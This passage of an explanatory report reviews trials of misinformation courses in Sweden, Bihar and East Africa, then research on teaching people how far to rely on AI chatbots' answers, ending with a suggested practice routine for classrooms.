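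The university's press release also quotes Nygren calling the teaching materials "scientifically tested". They were tested, but a teacher could take the phrase to mean that they had been shown to work.

### A longer course in Bihar

In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested a course on misinformation for 13- to 18-year-olds in Bihar, India's poorest state. Staff from a partner state agency asked families whether a child would like to take a free course with a government certificate. After 13,592 pupils in 583 villages had signed up, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the villages to lessons on misinformation and the rest to lessons in conversational English. Pupils didn't know which course they would get until the first session, so the two groups should have been equally keen.

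The course had four 90-minute sessions, two to three weeks apart, with homework in between. The first explained what misinformation is and what harm it does, and the second covered biases in people and in the media. In the third, pupils learned to judge sources, verify claims and decide what to share. In the fourth, they practised responding to relatives who spread false claims. One pupil played a parent repeating a health myth at dinner, and another had to answer without being rude.

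The teachers taught pupils to match the source to the topic, for example by asking a government community health worker about an illness. They did not hand out a list of good and bad news outlets. Only 11.5 per cent of the pupils owned a mobile phone, so the lessons used discussion and printed sheets.

In the weeks after the last session, the trained pupils scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the English group on telling true information from false and deciding what to share, and 0.21 standard deviations higher on judging the credibility of sources. These figures include every pupil the researchers could re-interview, even those who skipped sessions. On average, pupils attended about three of the four sessions.

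About four months after the course, the researchers phoned a random sample of 2,059 pupils. The advantage in discernment was still 0.26. The pupils were also 0.31 better at telling true political news from false, although the lessons had dealt only with health. This is stronger evidence of a general skill than the health results, because pupils can't have memorised the answers in class. Their parents had also improved, which suggests that some pupils shared what they had learned at home.

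The course did less to change behaviour. It had no overall effect on pupils' willingness to act against misinformation, though boys became more willing to take actions that required some effort. Amar and colleagues suggest that conservative expectations of girls made such action harder for them.

### Health lessons in East Africa

The Informed Health Choices project has followed pupils for longer. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined three randomised trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, with 11,344 pupils in 244 schools. Half of the schools added ten 40-minute lessons to their usual teaching over one term, and the rest taught as usual.

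The lessons were more about judging claims than the people who make them. They taught nine ideas, including that personal experience alone is not enough to show that a treatment works, and that a treatment is not necessarily safe or helpful just because many people use it. A pupil who understood these two ideas would want more than a happy customer's story or 40,000 shares before believing that Ruth's capsules work. The trials are therefore better evidence on whether the effects of teaching critical thinking can last than on how to teach sourcing.

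The test had 18 multiple-choice questions, two for each idea. Pupils needed 9 right answers to pass and 14 to show mastery. The differences in the last column are adjusted for variation between the schools.

| | Control schools | Schools with the lessons | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, just after the lessons | 25.7% | 58.1% | 33.3 points |
| Passed, one year later | 28.7% | 52.6% | 25.6 points |
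| Mastery, just after the lessons | 1.4% | 19.7% | 18.1 points |
| Mastery, one year later | 2.4% | 15.5% | 12.4 points |

Chesire and colleagues report that pupils retained 88 per cent of what they had learned. They compared pass rates in the trained schools just after the lessons and a year later, after subtracting the passes expected from guessing. But the control schools improved slightly over the year, and the trained schools' advantage over them fell from 33.3 to 25.6 points, so about 77 per cent of it remained. The effect after a year was still large. The gap in average scores works out at about 0.6 standard deviations, though the test closely matched the lessons, which tends to make effects look bigger.

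The article reports that retention was only about 50 per cent for the idea that treatments seldom have dramatic effects. This figure could mislead a teacher planning revision, because it seems to come from an arithmetical error. The pupils who answered both questions correctly make up 29 per cent of the total, not 21. With the correct percentage, retention is about 89 per cent, much the same as for the other ideas.

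The main weakness is that 27 per cent of the pupils did not take the second test. Even on the researchers' least favourable assumption about the missing scores, the trained schools' average was 11.1 percentage points higher, compared with 12.3 in the main analysis.

The team also asked ten pupils from each school to write down a health claim they had come across in the past week and assess it. In the trained schools, 23 per cent correctly identified the claim, what it was based on and how reliable it was, compared with about 12 per cent in the control schools. The lessons nearly doubled the share who could do this with a claim from their own lives, but more than three quarters of the trained pupils still couldn't. The two groups' reasons for following or ignoring the advice did not differ substantially.

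The lessons also had side effects. Half of the teachers had seen pupils relying on unreliable claims that the lessons had used as examples. The pupils seem to have remembered the claim but forgotten that the teacher had called it unreliable, much as readers can remember a claim and forget who made it. Teachers can reduce this risk by repeating, each time an example comes up, that it is unreliable and why. Most teachers (84 per cent) said that the lessons had led pupils to challenge things the teachers said, but only 10 per cent minded.

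### How long a course should be, and how to space it

The programmes with clear lasting effects were longer than the ones in Sweden.

| Programme | Pupils | Teaching time | Last test | Effect at the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish game or workshop | 459 in all | one lesson | about 3 months | none significant |
| Swedish subject lessons | 459 in all | about 3½ hours on average | 1 to 3 months | none significant |
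| Bihar course | 13,592 | 6 hours over 14 weeks | about 4 months | 0.26 SD |
| Informed Health Choices | 11,344 | about 7 hours over a term | 1 year | 25.6 points more passing |

The randomised comparisons show that the Bihar and East African programmes worked as whole packages. They don't show that the extra hours made the difference, because none of these trials randomly assigned pupils to a long or a short version of the same course. Only a comparison between studies suggests that length was the reason, and these studies also differed in country, test and size. Pupils in Bihar may also have had more to gain, since more than half of those in the control group believed that exorcism could cure snake bites.

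*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested a shorter course in India during the 2019 elections. In an experiment with 1,224 people, an hour of in-person training had no effect. This fits the idea that an hour is too little, but the Bihar course also differed in having homework, a certificate and lessons about health rather than a heated election.

The meta-analysis gives little evidence that length alone makes a course more effective. Half of the courses in it lasted 90 minutes or less. After Fendt and colleagues adjusted for a few very long courses, doubling the length was associated with an increase in effect of at most 0.03 standard deviations. Longer courses in lateral reading did have larger effects, by about 0.10 for every extra 100 minutes, while longer courses in sourcing had smaller ones. It seems unlikely that more teaching makes pupils worse at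 sourcing. The longer courses probably had harder aims or harder tests, so patterns like this are a poor basis for deciding how long a course should be.

A school that wants lasting results could reasonably plan for six or seven hours, because courses of that length have worked in large randomised trials that included a delayed test. A shorter course might also work but is riskier. Chesire and colleagues think even seven hours was too few, since 47 per cent of the trained pupils failed the test a year later. Those pupils' lessons were planned for 40 minutes but often took longer, sometimes as long as two hours.

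No study here compared teaching the same hours in one week with spreading them over a term. Both successful programmes spread their lessons out, but so do most school courses. The evidence for practice testing is better. Chesire and colleagues looked for teaching strategies that improve long-term learning, and only two of the 37 they considered most relevant had support from systematic reviews. One was practice testing, which probably works better than going over the material again. The other was drawing pupils' attention to the most important information.

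An earlier trial weakly suggests the same. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) followed up Ugandan children who had taken nine 80-minute lessons. According to Chesire and colleagues, the children's scores were higher after a year than just after the lessons. These children had textbooks and exercise books, while the secondary pupils had nothing to take home, so more practice could be the reason. They also had about 12 hours of teaching, compared with seven for the secondary pupils, and younger children may have improved more as they grew up.

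Pupils in both Bihar and East Africa also took a test soon after the lessons, and the test itself may have helped them remember, as testing did in the experiments by Capewell and colleagues. A school that copies the lessons should therefore copy the test as well. Each lesson could open with two short sources, one reliable and one not, for pupils to judge using the previous week's method. The teacher could also give a longer test at the end of term and a similar one a few months later.

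### Open web or prepared pages

In the meta-analysis, courses that let participants search the open internet had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for courses that used a limited set of websites and 0.38 for courses that used no digital technology. Fendt and colleagues think the open web works better because it resembles what people use at home, which makes sense. But only eight of the 64 studies used it, and the difference from no technology had a p-value of 0.066. Lateral reading also depends on searching, so its advantage and that of the open web may be the same effect.

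The Bihar trial shows that pupils can improve without going online, at least where few of them have internet access. Where pupils do have access, a teacher could start with prepared pages, so that the whole class can discuss the same problem, and move to live searches once pupils know what to look for. A trial could easily compare prepared pages with live searches by giving classes the same lessons with one or the other. Comparisons within a single programme are starting to appear. According to Schoenberger, a follow-on study in Brazilian public schools will compare two models for teaching media literacy.

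### Preparing the teachers

In Bihar, 50 people recruited for the trial taught the course instead of local school staff. DataLEADS, a media literacy organisation in Delhi, chose them from 400 applications through interviews and two days of training. They included journalists, professors and fact-checkers as well as schoolteachers. Amar and colleagues wanted a fair test of the course itself, and public school teachers in Bihar are overworked and often absent. The trial therefore does not show whether ordinary teachers would get the same results.

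The East African trials provide better evidence on this, because the schools' own teachers gave the lessons after a workshop of two or three days. The trials tested the workshop, lesson plans and lessons together, so they can't show how much the workshop contributed. However, only 61.5 per cent of teachers in the control schools passed the pupils' test at the one-year follow-up, compared with 93.5 per cent of the trained teachers. A school that gives an untrained teacher a lesson plan may therefore be asking them to teach ideas they haven't understood.

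Teachers valued the workshop. *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health*, a study of how the lessons went in Kenya, lists it among the things that helped, along with support from education officials and school management. These are opinions about what worked, not comparisons of schools with and without a workshop, but they agree with the test scores. Teachers across the three countries also complained that they lacked time and that the lessons did not count towards national examinations.

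Some direct evidence suggests that guidance matters. In two of their own studies, Fendt and colleagues taught lateral reading either with fixed materials or with support adapted to each learner, and the adapted support had larger effects. Across all 64 studies, however, the two kinds of support had similar effects (0.45 and 0.41), perhaps because many articles include too little detail about what the teacher did.

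### Which pupils gain

Age made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, but few of the participants were older adults, and Fendt and colleagues know of no controlled trial of lateral reading with young children. University graduates gained most, with an average effect of 0.78, but that average comes from only six results. The figure of 0.94 for groups with fewer than five learners per trainer comes from only three results. These are too few to justify excluding pupils or hiring many more tutors.

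The East African trials are more informative because they compared similar pupils with and without the lessons. Boys gained more than girls, and pupils in small classes gained more than those in large ones. The odds ratio, which measures how much the lessons raised the odds of passing, fell by about 1 per cent for each extra pupil, so it would be nearly a fifth lower in a class of 60 than in a class of 40. However, the trials did not assign class sizes, so the smaller gains in large classes may be due to other problems in those schools, such as a lack of money. Pupils with weak English were also less likely to pass the test, which was in English. Chesire and colleagues suggest translating the lessons.

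Gains also varied by country. In Rwanda, 50.5 per cent of trained pupils and 19.5 per cent of untrained pupils passed after a year, according to *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*. The adjusted gap was 31.8 percentage points in Rwanda and 20.8 in Kenya. Untrained pupils in Rwanda had the lowest scores of the three countries, so weak results before a course don't necessarily mean that a school's pupils can't benefit.

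Pupils may also need different things from a course. In the Swedish study, pupils on vocational tracks rated true news 0.34 standard deviations lower than other pupils did, but rated false news about the same. They needed practice in recognising good sources, which a course full of hoaxes would not have given them. Pupils who said they were good at finding information online judged the news no better than anyone else. A short test beforehand would therefore be a better way to choose who takes the course than letting pupils decide for themselves.

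## Training people to rely on AI tools to the right degree

Pupils who have learned sourcing and lateral reading start by finding out who wrote a page and what others say about the author. A chatbot's answer has no author to look up, so only some of these habits still work, and teachers have to find replacements for the rest.

### What carries over from source training

Readers can judge a human source by the speaker's interests, reputation and past record, and can often trace a claim back to whoever made it first. Kubsch argues that they can't do this with a language model, because its answer comes from more sources than anyone could name and nobody stakes a reputation on it. Readers then tend to judge the answer by an imaginary speaker they infer from its style. Someone who thinks of science as certain and technical imagines an expert and believes the answer. Someone whose community has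 been harmed by scientists may imagine a person to distrust, and reject the same answer even if it is correct.

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) point out in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that the concept of competence applies reasonably well to software, while benevolence and integrity fit it poorly. The table applies this distinction to the habits taught in source training.

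| Habit | What to do with a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| Ask what the author knows | Find out how often the tool is right on this topic |
| Ask what the author stands to gain | Ask this about the company that runs the tool |
| Look up the author | Look up the claim |
| Judge the sources cited | First make sure that they exist |
| Compare the claim with what one knows | Do the same |

The fourth habit needs an extra step, checking that the reference exists, because an invented reference looks just like a real one. Kubsch cites a check that found 44.5 per cent of the references were fabricated in research proposals an AI model drafted without consulting the literature. If the reference is real, the pupil can open it and use sourcing and lateral reading as usual.

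The first habit, checking the author's qualifications, changes most when the source is an AI tool. Pupils have to judge the tool by its record of accuracy instead, and they can only do this if people can learn such a record from experience.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn how much to rely on an AI's stated confidence. They recruited 200 adults online. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 per cent. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. They earned one cent for each correct judgment.

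The colours had equal numbers of dots, so nobody could check the AI's answer by looking. The researchers made the AI right in half the rounds, and only its confidence score gave any clue about which ones. Someone who always believed the AI would be correct 50 per cent of the time, while an ideal observer who knew what the scores meant could reach 97 per cent.

Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI, assigned at random. The typical scores in the table come from the researchers' settings.

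| Version | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgments, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

An overconfident AI misled people at first, but they ended up judging it as well as the standard one. By the last ten rounds they accepted only 19 per cent of its wrong answers, down from 62 per cent at the start, but still accepted 92 per cent of its right ones. With the standard AI, d′, a measure of how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, calculated from the pooled rates.

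The reversed AI was much harder to learn. At first, people accepted 68 per cent of its wrong answers and only 51 per cent of its right ones. They later improved, accepting 35 per cent of the wrong answers and 73 per cent of the right ones, but 44 per cent of people were still correct in no more than 60 per cent of the last 20 rounds. Fewer than 15 per cent did that badly with any other version.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model based on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50 per cent and positive above it. The model assumes that

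log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is a person's baseline trust in the AI and w is the weight she gives its score. After each round, she compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the accuracy she expected, and adjusts b and w by a fraction of the difference.

A person using the overconfident AI starts with typical values of b = 0.62 and w of about 0.55, so she expects an answer given with 60 per cent confidence to be right 70 per cent of the time. If it is wrong, the difference between the outcome (0) and her expectation is −0.70. The estimated learning rate for baseline trust after such an error is 0.46, so b falls by 0.32, and she expects the next answer of this kind to be right about 63 per cent of the time. After 50 rounds, b is −1.9 and w is about 2.8, and she expects 32 per cent of these answers to be right. She now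 rejects them, but she still trusts them too much, because about 1 per cent were actually right.

To use the reversed AI's confidence score correctly, people need a negative w. The average w was −2.15 among those who learned to do this and 0.01 among those who did not, who had in effect stopped using the score. People in the experiments by Ota and colleagues also made too little use of sources that were usually wrong. A teacher can therefore expect people to correct for a tool whose confidence scores are generally too high, but not to make good use of one whose scores are higher when it is more likely to be wrong.

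Real chatbots offer worse conditions for learning than this experiment, in which the scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly and people got feedback immediately. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students who got no feedback kept following an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. The experiment with the scores also lasted only about nine minutes, so it can't show whether people remember what they learned or apply it to another tool.

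### Whether AI literacy lessons improve discernment

Most lessons about AI explain how it works and where it fails, but don't include this kind of practice. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) was among the earlier studies of such lessons. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports that Chiang and Yin's 2021 experiment had found that a short warning about AI doing worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. That alone doesn't show that people got better at telling good advice from bad, since a warning may also put them off good advice. Puppart and Aru also describe a more encouraging 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

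Puppart and Aru's own trial had the opposite result. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limitations and how to use it. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Four of the recommendations were wrong. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

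| | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 56% | 49% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

The fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in under-reliance was. The text seems to have made students less trusting but no more discerning, though with so few students the true effect on d′ could be quite different. Students who read the text still felt they had learned more about using ChatGPT wisely.

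When students rejected a wrong recommendation, they went on to find the right answer to the puzzle only 22 times out of 69, or 32 per cent. Guessing among the four remaining options would have given 25 per cent. Lessons in doubting an AI also need to teach students what to do after they reject its recommendation.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a more practical lesson with 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15. In a two-hour workshop, pupils learned how language models fail, then predicted whether a prompt (the question typed into the chatbot) would get a good answer, tried it and revised it. Two days later, they and a comparison group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out necessary information.

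Workshop pupils accepted 52 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67 per cent in the comparison group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent. Their final answers scored slightly higher (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3). They also scored higher on telling good prompts from bad ones (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), but this difference was not significant, and response bias did not differ. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had.

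This is promising because the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments failed to act on their doubts. The main weaknesses of the evidence are that the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable instead of at random and left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test. Also, the d′ measures skill at judging prompts, which is different from skill at telling true answers from false ones.

Other trials measured knowledge or attitudes. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), interactive lessons raised scores on questions about AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who took part in a role-playing lesson scored higher on an AI literacy scale than the control group, but rated their own ability to recognise AI persuasion no higher than the control group rated theirs. Such scores are a poor substitute for testing how people rely on AI. In the French study, questionnaire answers did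 not predict how pupils used the chatbot. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which AI-literate users overestimated their own performance more than others did.

In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images with Australian adults who had not been to university. Both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions but did not change their willingness to ask lower-risk ones. That is a sensible distinction, but the results concern when people intend to use ChatGPT, not whether they can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

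Simply urging people to be sceptical of AI advice does not seem to help them use it better. In two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, participants classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that calls for scepticism did not improve participants' performance and tended to reduce it.

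Teaching people a tool's particular strengths and weaknesses suits the problem better, but people can draw the wrong conclusions from examples. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), 25 of 50 participants worked out the right lesson from each example. Another 14 drew lessons that were too broad. One such lesson was that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about a certain group of musicians.

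### Changing the tool instead of the person

A designer could try to make training unnecessary by having the tool show how uncertain it is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American adults eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, another older model. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty scores, and others saw them for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Participants could also open links or search the web. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

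| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or helped people separate right answers from wrong ones. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often overall. Scores for each reasoning step made people check less. They opened links for 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent without scores, and searched the web for 25 per cent, compared with 34 per cent.

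People sometimes lose nothing by checking less. Those who saw scores for each step searched about twice as often when the answer was wrong (34 per cent) as when it was right (16 per cent), so they seem to have saved some effort on answers that didn't need checking. They were no more accurate, though. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's scores were often too confident to help much. Participants also had only eight questions to learn what the scores meant, whereas Li and Steyvers gave theirs 50 rounds with feedback.

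Labels that identify AI content can also raise or lower trust. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) showed social media posts to 60 Chinese high school students. A simple label increased trust in comments by AI bots but reduced trust in news posts with AI-generated images, although half of those posts were true.

Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept an answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Kubsch cites 2021 work showing that it can reduce over-reliance. He objects that the prompt to think comes from the interface, so the protection ends when the learner opens a different tool. MIT Media Lab distinguishes systems that give people answers, which may help them with the task but weaken their own ability, from systems that guide users with questions, which may be better for learning.

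Motivation alone doesn't make up for an inaccurate tool. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Paying people for correct answers raised their accuracy from 9 to 16 per cent, still below the 27 per cent that people achieved without AI.

### Putting the safeguard in the learner

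Kubsch concludes that lasting protection has to come from the learner. Schools can't control every system their pupils will use, and a trustworthy classroom tutor doesn't protect pupils outside the classroom. Knowing how AI works doesn't help pupils who never think to question an answer. They need a disposition to act on small signs that something doesn't fit, even when the answer sounds authoritative.

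He illustrates this with a pupil who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces lower each time. A correct answer is that some of the energy turns into heat and sound when the ball hits the floor. If the AI says that each bounce uses up energy, a pupil who knows that energy is conserved can reject the answer at once. But it might say that gravity does negative work on the way up and so dissipates some of the ball's energy. This is wrong too, because the ball regains on the way down the kinetic energy it lost to gravity on the way up. The pupil has to notice that she can't tell whether the explanation fits what she knows, and work through it instead of letting the terminology persuade her.

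Kubsch would build this habit by having pupils evaluate the AI's answers from the first lesson. At first, the teacher shows them how, marks claims worth checking, and supplies facts that beginners lack. She gradually withdraws this help, but the pupils judge the answers themselves throughout.

Nobody has yet tested this disposition by measuring it. The closest evidence Kubsch offers is a 2024 study by Bastani and others, in which students whose AI tutor gave them answers did well in practice but worse in a later exam without it. Students whose tutor withheld answers avoided this harm but did no better than those without AI. This suggests that students learn less when they skip the thinking, but the study didn't measure anyone's vigilance. Kubsch accepts that if vigilance predicts nothing beyond what students' depth of engagement already predicts, engagement is the better explanation because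 it is simpler. He also leaves open whether a habit lasts if it is built with support that is gradually withdrawn.

Novices may also lack the knowledge they need for checking. Kubsch replies that they need only some related knowledge, not the answer itself. In the ball example, the pupil needs only the conservation of energy. But Ruth knows nothing that conflicts with a claim about an obscure herbal extract. In such a case, Kubsch advises leaving the question open and taking it to someone who can check. Ruth can follow this advice only if she realises that she doesn't know, and people are often sure of wrong answers.

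Checking also takes time, and someone who checks everything loses the benefit of the tool. Kubsch therefore accepts that some errors will get through, and wants users to check claims more carefully when they are more likely to be unreliable. He doesn't say how users should judge that likelihood.

Others object that relying on the learner lets companies avoid responsibility. Kubsch answers that regulation and training complement each other. The experiments support him, since Li and Steyvers' participants needed both an informative signal from the tool and practice in reading it.

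### A practice routine

The following routine is a design inferred from these results. Nobody has tested it as a programme.

1. **Sample the tool's answers.** Choose two or three topics that learners really ask about, and put 20 typical questions on each to the chatbot. Use questions with answers that a textbook, an official source or a calculation can settle. Keep every answer, because picking out the interesting mistakes would distort the error rate.
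2. **Record a judgment first.** For each answer, learners write down whether they believe it, how sure they are from 50 to 100 per cent, and why.
3. **Give feedback immediately.** Learners find out whether the answer was right and, if it was wrong, what they could have noticed or looked up.
4. **Count the results by topic.** Learners note how often the tool was wrong, how many right and wrong answers they accepted, and how often they were right when they felt sure. They can also count whether the chatbot was right more often when it sounded certain.
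5. **Write a checking rule for each topic.** The teacher corrects rules that are too broad. "It's bad at history" may need to become "It gets dates in our town's history wrong".

A good chatbot may make only one or two errors in 20 answers, which is too few for learners to practise spotting them. The teacher can therefore collect a second set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Learners should use the second set only to practise and measure how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, and should estimate the chatbot's error rate from the first set.

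The rule should depend on the stakes as well as the error rate. Checking is worth the effort when

error rate × share of errors the check would catch × harm of a wrong answer > cost of checking

The harm from an error and the effort of checking for it need the same unit, such as the minutes a person would give up to avoid either one. As an invented example, suppose a check takes Ruth five minutes and catches 80 per cent of errors.

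| Topic | Wrong answers (of 20) | Harm of a wrong answer | Expected benefit of checking | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film trivia | 4 | 5 minutes | 0.8 minutes | Don't check |
| Train times | 3 | 60 minutes | 7.2 minutes | Check before leaving |
| Medicines | 1 | 10,000 minutes | 400 minutes | Always ask a pharmacist |

Ruth most needs to check the chatbot's answers about medicines, even though it does best on them. Even if it had made no errors in 20 answers, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. Kubsch cites an audit in which physicians judged 5 to 13 per cent of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe, so Ruth should still check with the pharmacist even if she finds no errors in a small sample.

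Over several weeks, the teacher can give pupils less and less help. At first she marks the sentences they should check. Later she says only that some answers in the set are wrong. Finally, she includes a few saved answers in ordinary homework without comment and tells pupils about the errors afterwards. Pupils who still miss errors they know enough to catch should get this help for longer.

To find out whether the routine works, a school would compare a class that follows it with one that spends the same time using the chatbot without feedback. Both classes would judge a new balanced set of answers immediately afterwards and again some months later. The school would compare their d′ (how well they tell correct answers from wrong ones) and c (how inclined they are to accept or reject answers). It should also test a topic the class did not practise and a different chatbot, since learners may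 have memorised one tool's weaknesses. When the chatbot's maker replaces the model, learners need to check a fresh sample of answers before relying on their old rules.
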